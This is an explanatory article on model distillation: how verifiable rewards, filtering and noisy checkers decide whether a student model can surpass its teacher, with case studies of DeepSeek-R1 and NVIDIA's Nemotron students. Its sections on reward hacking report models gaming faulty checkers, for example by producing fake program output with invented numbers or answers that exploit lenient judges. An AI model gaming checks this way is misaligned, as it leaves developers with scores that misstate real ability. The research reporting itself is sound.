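# Verifiable and Unverifiable Domains: Where Student Models Can Surpass Their Teachers

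## Teachers, students and checkers

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to put much of a large model's ability into a smaller and cheaper one, and a developer behind the frontier (a follower) can use it to learn from the leaders' models. Students often fall somewhat short of their teachers, but some have scored higher, mostly in competition mathematics, programming and similar work. The usual explanation is that in those fields a program can check whether an answer is right, so the student can keep learning from its own attempts after it has learned what it can from the teacher.

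Two hypothetical student models have the same teacher. The first trains on the teacher's worked solutions to ten thousand contest problems, each with a numerical answer. Once it imitates the teacher reasonably well, the developer has it attempt new problems, checks its final answers against an answer key, and reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. This second stage doesn't depend on the teacher. The other student trains on ten thousand of the teacher's short stories. It can also write thousands of new stories, but there is no answer key for them. The developer can ask the teacher or readers which stories are good, train another model to predict readers' preferences, or stop at imitation. If the usual explanation is right, the first student has a way to surpass its teacher, while the second has a much poorer one, or none.

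### How a student learns

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised training on a teacher's outputs continues the same procedure on different text. The developer collects prompts with the teacher's responses and adjusts the student to make each token of those responses more probable. Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is soon continuing text unlike anything in its training, and its errors compound. Lu also cites an earlier finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

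Rejection sampling adds a filter to this process, so the developer draws many outputs and trains only on those that pass some check. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew several responses per prompt from an intermediate version of the model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Such a filter can help when a system recognises good outputs more reliably than it produces them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

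Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes further and turns the check into the training signal. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, for a method that keeps the older machinery of learning from human feedback but puts a verification function where the reward model used to be. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 that skipped supervised training altogether, shows the steps. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave an attempt 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong (with a separate reward for correct formatting). The algorithm then computed an "advantage" for each attempt:

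advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring formatting, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. This signal is crude because it doesn't show the student where in a long solution the mistake was. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text token by token, is one remedy. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the correctness reward provides no training signal, even if the checker is perfect. This lack of signal on tasks the model never solves is called the cold start problem.

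On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Those figures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a question 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Several attempts may therefore produce a correct answer for a checker to reward, even when a single attempt usually fails.

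For tasks that no rule can score, developers commonly train a reward model, which learns to predict human or expert ratings and then scores outputs. DeepSeek's reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses rated by another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek-V3 therefore taught R1 through its ratings as well as through text. DeepSeek-AI used these preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step final stage, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but performance on the task doesn't improve. By contrast, R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

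That contrast fits the usual explanation, but other results from the same stage complicate it. During that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness with a model as judge, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose from 78.1 to 79.8. A score can therefore rise without a checker. It is harder to know how much the answers improved, because the judge in the test and the judge behind the reward may give high scores to the same kinds of answers.

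### From answer keys to later outcomes

Most tasks are harder to check than a contest problem and easier to check than a short story. Training depends on who or what checks the answer, how long checking takes, and what mistakes the checker makes.

| Verdict | What supplies it | Time needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A program that compares the final answer with a key | Under a second | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
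| Tests | A program that runs the student's code | Seconds to minutes, more for large software | Passes code that fails on inputs no test covers |
| Trained grader | A model trained to score proofs or other text | Seconds to minutes | Rewards patterns that only resemble good work |
| Rubric | A judge, usually a model, that applies a list of criteria | Seconds to minutes | Misses whatever the list leaves out |
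| Overall preference | A person, a judge model or a reward model | Seconds for a model, minutes for a person | Favours length, position or a familiar style |
| Later outcome | Events, such as the result of a trial | Days to years | Mixes the quality of the work with luck |

Programs that check answers against a key can reject correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checking programs on responses to questions from four mathematical training sets. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on a harder set, because hand-written rules do not cover every equivalent form (90° for 0.5π, or 180 minutes for 3 hours). They rejected correct answers more often when the model was stronger, which is a problem for a student close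 to its teacher's level that is still improving.

The obvious fix is to have a language model recheck rejected answers. Huang and colleagues found that this raised a student's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but it also made reward hacking possible. Some of the judge models accepted empty characters or garbled text as correct. Judges fine-tuned for the task were more accurate on a fixed sample but easier to exploit during training. Accuracy on a fixed sample is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when a student is optimising against it. Fine-tuned judges are not always more accurate, either. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a small general-purpose model agreed with the true labels on 92% of 168 test items, while specially tuned verifiers stayed below 90%, mainly because they rejected correct answers.

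A code checker's error rate depends on its tests. For thousands of contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek-AI had an older model write them, discarded any that known correct programs failed, and selected those that caught known faulty ones. A checker also has to be fast enough to train against. DeepSeek-AI did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area.

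DeepSeek left written proofs out of R1's mathematical training because it considered their correctness hard to determine. Proofs in a formal language, however, belong with exact answers because a proof checker can verify them by rule. DeepSeek also tried using a trained grader for the individual steps of a solution, but abandoned it because the company could not reliably define a step or determine whether one was correct, and because of reward hacking.

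Rubrics break a vague verdict into smaller, less vague ones. In a typical design described in Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a medical question comes with 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A judge model marks each as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is equivalent to RLVR, so there is no sharp line between the two methods. A judge's biases have more influence when it gives only an overall preference. Wolfe lists biases toward longer answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own writing. He also notes that judges do badly on prompts they could not solve themselves, so a teacher acting as judge is least reliable on prompts where the student might be ahead.

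We can't give a general error rate for the rows of the table below the first, partly because measuring a judge's errors requires comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones. For a short story, those are usually the opinions of expert readers, who disagree with one another.

### Verifier's law

The best-known general statement of the idea is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), which starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do, and some are harder to check. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits people, though anyone can propose one in a sentence. People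 can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a contest problem or a good set of tests for a program.

Verifier's law then holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable in his sense:

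- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

A contest problem with an answer key has the first four properties, and averaging over many problems gives something like the fifth. The short story perhaps has speed and scale, if a model judges it.

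Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put forward a similar view a few months later in *Verifiability* (2025). He asks how far an AI can practise a task. The task must be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Skills that don't meet these conditions have to come from generalisation or from "weaker means like imitation". Distillation is imitation, so on this view a student model learning to write short stories can learn only by the weaker means.

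Both are hypotheses, and the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. There are therefore hardly any unverifiable benchmarks for comparison, and success on the verifiable ones cannot show that AI solved them because they were verifiable.

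Karpathy himself offered a rival explanation, that models improve where labs choose to invest. In a 2026 talk he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he amended his view to "verifiable" plus "labs care". His example is chess, where he attributes much of the improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to somebody's decision to add many chess games to the training data. Mathematics and code are easy to check, but developers have also invested heavily in them, in both money and data, so success there fits either explanation. He also allowed that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, even writing, with a council of model judges. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, since any success at writing could count as a success of verification. To keep the hypothesis testable, one has to fix in advance where a task sits in the table above. It then counts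 against the hypothesis if a student clearly passes its teacher with only a preference judge to learn from, or if a student stays behind despite a fast, accurate checker and tasks within its reach.

### What counts as surpassing

A student surpasses its teacher when it scores higher than that particular teacher on the same test under comparable conditions. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME with one attempt per question, but 86.7% when it answered each question repeatedly and the most common answer counted. A student scored the second way would appear to beat an identical teacher scored the first way by almost nine points. Differences in response length limits, access to tools and prior exposure to the questions can also distort a comparison. Held-out tests are preferable because their questions were never public, which guards against prior exposure. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of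 Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that reasoning gains from RLVR should count as provisional without such controls. A student can also surpass its teacher at contest problems but be worse in other ways. The same paper warns that a headline score can hide side effects, including a reduced tendency to abstain and poorer calibration.

A student's win over its teacher also doesn't show where the ability came from. The student usually starts from a capable base model, so the teacher is rarely its only source of skill. DeepSeek-AI compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Training on R1's outputs gave clearly better results on every benchmark than more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, so the teacher contributed a good deal. But the base model matters too. In early experiments with small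 general models, reinforcement learning alone brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, whereas Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o after similar training. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning models, so it could not have been trained on their outputs.

Some teachers do not appear in a model's training records. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic data in the pre-training of R1's base model, but some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 may therefore have learned a little from OpenAI's models before DeepSeek chose a teacher for it.

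## How filtering lifts a student above its teacher

A student that imitates everything its teacher writes also imitates the mistakes. If the developer first removes some of them, the student trains on text that is better on average than what the teacher produces, and it can finish ahead of the teacher although the teacher wrote every word. Three numbers determine how much the filter helps: the teacher's success rate on a question (p), the share of correct outputs that the check accepts (t), and the share of wrong outputs that it accepts by mistake (f). Among the outputs the developer keeps, the share of correct ones is

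p·t ÷ (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 40% of the teacher's outputs are correct. An exact checker accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, so all the outputs it keeps are correct. If a judge accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, the correct share of what it keeps is 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.24), or about 57%. If a judge accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, the share stays at 40% however strict the judge is, and filtering only reduces the amount of data.

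The teacher can be quite unreliable. If it has a 40% chance of solving each question on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. An exact checker will find the correct attempts, so the student can be trained on a correct solution to nearly every question.

That calculation assumes the teacher has a 40% chance of solving each question. A teacher that always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same average, but eight attempts are then no better than one. Filtering helps only on questions that the teacher sometimes, but not always, gets right.

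An imperfect judge also helps less on hard questions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a generator that faces easy and hard tasks, and a verifier described by its completeness and soundness, which are t and 1 − f in the formula above. The judge that raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 57% raises it from 10% to only 18%. If the teacher succeeds once in a hundred attempts, even a checker that accepts every correct output and just 1% of the wrong ones leaves a training set that is about half wrong. Filtering is therefore less effective on the questions where a student has the most to gain.

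*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested filtering on small models trained to do arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered outputs did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as many training examples. Filtering the outputs with an exact check nearly doubled accuracy. The trained model passed its generator when verifier quality reached about 0.6 on the paper's scale, where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

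### Repeating the filter

If filtering with a mediocre judge raises the share of correct outputs from 40% to 57%, a developer might run the accepted outputs through the same judge again. Whether the second pass raises the share further depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

If 40% of outputs are correct, the odds of a correct output are 2 to 3. Each pass multiplies those odds by t ÷ f, where t is the share of correct outputs the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the odds double each time, provided that the judge's errors are independent from one pass to the next. A different judge might accept every correct output but always accept the same 40% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they share a plausible mistake. After the first pass, it accepts every wrong output that remains, so further passes remove nothing.

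| Passes through the judge | Independent errors (t = 0.8, f = 0.4) | Same errors every time (t = 1, f = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% correct | 40% correct |
| One | 57% | 62.5% |
| Two | 73% | 62.5% |
| Three | 84% | 62.5% |

The judge in the right-hand column is more accurate in a single test, with the right verdict on 76% of the teacher's outputs against 68% for the other judge. But its systematic error limits the share of correct outputs among those it keeps, and neither further passes nor more samples from the teacher can raise that limit. Repeated passes can keep raising this share when a judge's errors are independent, but they also discard correct outputs. After three passes, about a quarter of all outputs remain, and half of the correct ones are gone.

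Adding different judges can remedy this only if their errors also differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker error, one of which found that nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. In the table's first column, two independent passes bring the share of correct outputs to 73%, while nine would bring it above 99%.

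*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that repeatedly trains on its own filtered outputs. Filtering improves the model at first because it removes random variation. In the long run the model converges on the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. The proof covers an idealised setting much simpler than a language model, but the ceiling in the table has the same cause.

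### The generation-verification gap

For many tasks the only available judge is another model, or the same model that wrote the outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out to measure how much such a judge is worth. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = average score of the outputs after filtering − average score before filtering

In the example above, the judge raises accuracy from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible (here 17 of 60 points, or 29%), because a generator that is nearly always right can improve only slightly.

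In their framework, the student's score is the teacher's score plus the gap, minus whatever the student loses by imitating the filtered outputs imperfectly. The student therefore overtakes its teacher when the gap is larger than that loss. If it loses 10 points in imitation, a gap of 17 points puts it 7 points ahead. Without a filter, it finishes 10 points behind, which is the ordinary result of distillation.

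Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and then judge their own answers, for example by reasoning about each one and then scoring it. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from most judging methods, although they could solve some of the problems. Larger models gained, and with some methods the relative gain rose steadily with the computing power used for pre-training. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

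On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so rereading its own answer adds little.

Their sudoku result is harder to reconcile with verifier's law. The puzzles used only a four-by-four grid, and a short program could have checked every one perfectly. Yet when four Qwen-2 models relied on their own judgment to improve, the largest went from about 9% correct to 26%, and the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. Even when a task is easy to verify, the developer still needs a checker that can do it, and a language model may not be able to.

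Repeated rounds of self-training brought little further improvement. The gap on mathematics problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. This looks like the case in the right-hand column of the table, where the only mistakes left are soon ones the judge cannot detect. Requiring an answer to pass several judging methods helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 together, so their errors overlapped but were not identical. Some of the apparent progress came from learning to put the answer in the required format rather than from better reasoning, which is why two of the models scored higher than their own filtered training data after one round.

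A model can also judge outputs well without being able to produce correct ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given a correct and an incorrect route on a new network, the model preferred the correct one 99% of the time, but it could not generate any correct routes. Such a judge could be very useful to a student, but only alongside a generator that sometimes succeeds, because if p is zero there are no correct outputs for the judge to find.

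#### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Later work complicates the trivia result. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. With enough exposure, most could do both, and the gap between recognition and recall closed. The gap reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition. A trivia test might therefore find no gap if the model has seen most of the facts either very often or hardly at all.

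Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to confirm scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. According to the filtering formula, filtering at those rates would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%. That estimate is probably much too high, because the researchers supplied the false scores, whereas a filter has to reject the model's own wrong answers, which are harder to reject because the model itself produced them. Song and colleagues tested that harder case, and this difference may explain much of the disagreement.

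The findings are less encouraging for distillation. Smaller models rarely recalled a fact the larger model in their family had missed. They also lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, which makes them poor filters. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall. Filtering may help a student learn facts its teacher recalls unreliably, but it can't supply facts the teacher never learned.

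### Reinforcement learning with a noisy checker

In RLVR the verdict is the reward, so a checker's mistakes affect every update. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how bad a checker can be before learning fails. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability t, and a wrong one with probability f. The expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is therefore

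(t − f) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes correct answers more probable if t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, is positive. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, training makes wrong answers more probable.

This is also the condition for a filter to help, but in theory, using the judge as a reward improves a student much more than filtering once. The judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4 has a J of 0.4. Filtering once with it raises the accuracy of a 40% teacher's outputs to 57%. Used as a reward, it should in theory bring a student close to 100% eventually, because the student keeps making new attempts and the judge's random errors average out. The noise slows training, which needs roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5 as it would without noise.

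Rad and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write Python programs. They randomly flipped some of the verdicts from a good test suite. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Correct programs accepted (t) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
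| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also show that wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. They would differ far more as filters, because filtering depends on the ratio of t to f. If 40% of a teacher's outputs were correct, the first checker would keep only correct outputs, while 49% of the outputs kept by the second would be correct. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

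The larger problem is that the theory treats errors as random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on sums with decimals, using an otherwise exact checker with specific faults built in. Random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers both mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

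Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was much worse. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one, the models soon learned to produce such answers. By about step 50 the checker accepted almost everything, so f had risen to nearly 1, J had fallen to nearly zero, and progress stopped. Another faulty checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The models began to write fake program output with made-up numbers, and their accuracy collapsed.

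An error rate measured before training would not have predicted these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently over- or underestimate. Using an exact checker at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

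These faults were deliberately simple, but Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the same conclusion. They find that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate, and that the most important factor is whether the student can learn to trigger them. In one study they cover, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that correctly classifies 81% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones has a J of 0.62, so under the random-error theory it should have worked well.

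The same judge can also miss more wrong answers when they come from a stronger generator. Another study in the survey found that a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% from stronger ones. In the filtering formula, f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

A model can also improve without meeting the threshold. Random rewards have a J of zero, yet they raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, while a comparable Llama model could do so for only 4%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model,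 44 use one from the Qwen family, so this uncertainty weakens the literature as a whole.

### Surpassing a teacher without a checker

A student can sometimes surpass its teacher even when nothing outside the two models checks the answers. The simplest way is to average out the teacher's random errors. Suppose again that the teacher answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and that no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. The most common answer over many attempts is then almost certainly right, and a student that learns to give it will be right more often than a teacher that answers once. But if the teacher makes a systematic error, so that one wrong answer appears 45% of the time, the student will learn that answer and be wrong more often than the teacher.

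In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on such votes. A Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters answered each question several times, and an answer counted as correct if more than 70% of the attempts agreed on it. A student with 3 billion parameters first imitated the agreeing solutions, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same votes. The student scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics, against 81.0% for the teacher. It scored only 79.9% after imitation alone, so it needed reinforcement learning to surpass the teacher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, both models scored about 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student stayed more than ten points behind on both tests.

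This is some evidence against the usual explanation, because the reward didn't come from an answer key. But the margin is small, and the tasks have exact answers, which make it much easier to hold a simple vote. Zhang and colleagues also used performance on validation questions to choose which version of the student to keep, so true answers probably contributed to the result.

A student can also learn from a vote among its own answers, with each answer rewarded if it matches the majority. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and so correctly received zero reward. This training can bring large gains on small sets of questions, but in long runs on large sets it eventually collapses as the model becomes more certain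 of its own mistakes. A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. In one case, true labels for 20% of the problems, carefully chosen, were enough.

A student can also surpass its teacher by starting from a better base model. If it already has most of the skill from pre-training, it only needs the teacher's examples to learn what the task is. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The larger model usually scored higher than its teacher, which it could not have done by simply copying it. On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 closed roughly half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve with true labels. Adding a training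 term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%.

The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and the student recovered only about a tenth of the difference. Of the tasks in the study, this is the closest to judging a short story. Weak-to-strong training works when the student already represents the right distinction and can't easily imitate the teacher's errors. With enough training on the teacher's labels, the student starts to learn those errors too. Another limit is that filtering a larger model's answers with a smaller model did not reliably improve the results in Song and colleagues' cross-checking experiments a year later.

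Imitation without a stronger base model or a filter has a poor record of closing the gap between student and teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters considered most of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving they closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

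Developers have since had much more success with imitation, most visibly in the models DeepSeek trained on R1's worked solutions. This does not overturn the 2023 finding, because those solutions covered the kinds of problems on which DeepSeek tested the students, the Qwen base models were already strong in mathematics, and DeepSeek had filtered out many of the wrong answers before training.

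## Two students that passed DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's own students of R1 did not catch up with it. The company trained six open models, four from Qwen and two from Meta's Llama family, to imitate R1 using 800,000 of its samples. It expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores substantially but left that step to others. The figures below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming contest problems with tests.

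| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

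With one attempt per question, every student scores below R1 on every test. Voting closes much of the gap in mathematics, so the students could often find the right answer but didn't give it reliably. Reinforcement learning should be good at fixing that. The chip maker NVIDIA tried it on several students of DeepSeek's models, and two of the students passed their teacher on some tests.

### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

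The first was Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-Nemotron*. NVIDIA made it by slimming down Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and training it further. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Ultra uses all 253 billion of its parameters, so the student does more computation per token than its teacher. Ultra was also strong before training on R1's reasoning, scoring 88.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 87.1 for R1's base model.

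NVIDIA first trained Ultra to imitate R1. For mathematics, R1 generated 16 solutions to each problem, and NVIDIA discarded those that did not reach the expected answer. If a problem had no known answer, NVIDIA treated the most common one as correct. After this stage, Ultra came close to R1 on several tests but did not beat it on any reasoning test.

NVIDIA then trained Ultra with reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions. Ultra wrote 16 responses to each question, and another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged whether the final answer matched a reference answer, which could be a number, a sentence or a paragraph. Judging therefore required no knowledge of science, only the ability to recognise when two answers meant the same thing. Ultra also received a reward for correct formatting. NVIDIA dropped questions that a smaller model in the same family answered correctly at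 least 75% of the time, and arranged the rest roughly from easy to hard. The run took about 140,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. NVIDIA finished with two short training stages for instruction following and user preferences.

| Test | After imitation | Final model | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
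| LiveCodeBench | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Arena Hard (judge model) | not reported | 87.0 | 92.0 |

Only Ultra's lead on GPQA is large enough to take seriously. The AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, more than either of Ultra's leads on that exam. On GPQA, Ultra is ahead by about nine questions out of 198. That lead may be slightly inflated, because NVIDIA used a subset of the reasoning benchmarks to choose which version of the model to keep. On Arena Hard, where a judge model compares answers to users' requests, Ultra scored five points lower than DeepSeek-R1.

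Bercovich and colleagues conclude from this that "distillation inherently sets an upper bound on the student's performance", and that a student needs large-scale reinforcement learning to go further. This is a fair description of their own run but too strong as a general rule, since small arithmetic models have passed their generator after training on well-filtered outputs, and OpenAI's weak-to-strong students passed weaker teachers by imitation alone. Still, imitation rarely takes a student past a strong teacher in practice, even when the developer has filtered out many of the teacher's mistakes. Too much imitation can also make a model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA had versions of Ultra that scored higher after imitation, but it started reinforcement learning from an earlier version because the final results were better.

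There is another reason not to make too much of the GPQA result. R1-Zero, which skipped supervised training, scored 75.8 on GPQA, while R1, which went through several further stages to make it more readable and helpful, scored 71.5. Ultra's 76.0 did surpass its teacher, R1, but it is about level with R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken Ultra only to roughly the level DeepSeek had already reached with the same method.

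### Nemotron-Cascade

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the second student from Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters. The main teacher was R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that is 48 times as large as the student. The original R1 wrote the first batch of mathematics, science and programming solutions, and R1-0528 wrote a second batch with longer reasoning. Together they supplied more than 4.6 million solutions in mathematics alone.

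After imitation, the student went through five stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own reward:

- **Preferences.** A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the student's answers. It had learned from 82,000 pairs of better and worse responses, many of them rated by people. NVIDIA kept mathematics and contest programming out of this stage because it did not trust the reward model there. In an early experiment, including mathematics had cost two points on AIME 2025.
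- **Instruction following.** A program checked whether the answer obeyed explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Answers that passed also received a bonus from the reward model, because a bad summary of under 300 words still obeys a 300-word limit.
- **Mathematics.** A program compared the final answer with a key and gave 1 or 0. It also penalised switching languages in the middle of the reasoning.
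- **Contest programming.** The student's program received 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.
- **Software repair.** A judge model compared the student's fix with the one a human programmer had written. The reward was the probability that the judge gave to "yes" when asked if the fix resolved the problem. Nobody ran the code.

The final model scored higher than R1-0528 on some tests and well below it on others. All scores are for a single attempt. LiveCodeBench Pro uses harder contest problems, IFBench tests how well a model follows unusual constraints, and SWE-bench Verified tests how well it fixes 500 real bugs in existing software.

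| Test | What decides the score | Student | R1-0528 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Tests | 77.5 | 74.8 | +2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Tests | 74.6 | 73.3 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, easy (April–July 2025) | Tests | 68.9 | 63.9 | +5.0 |
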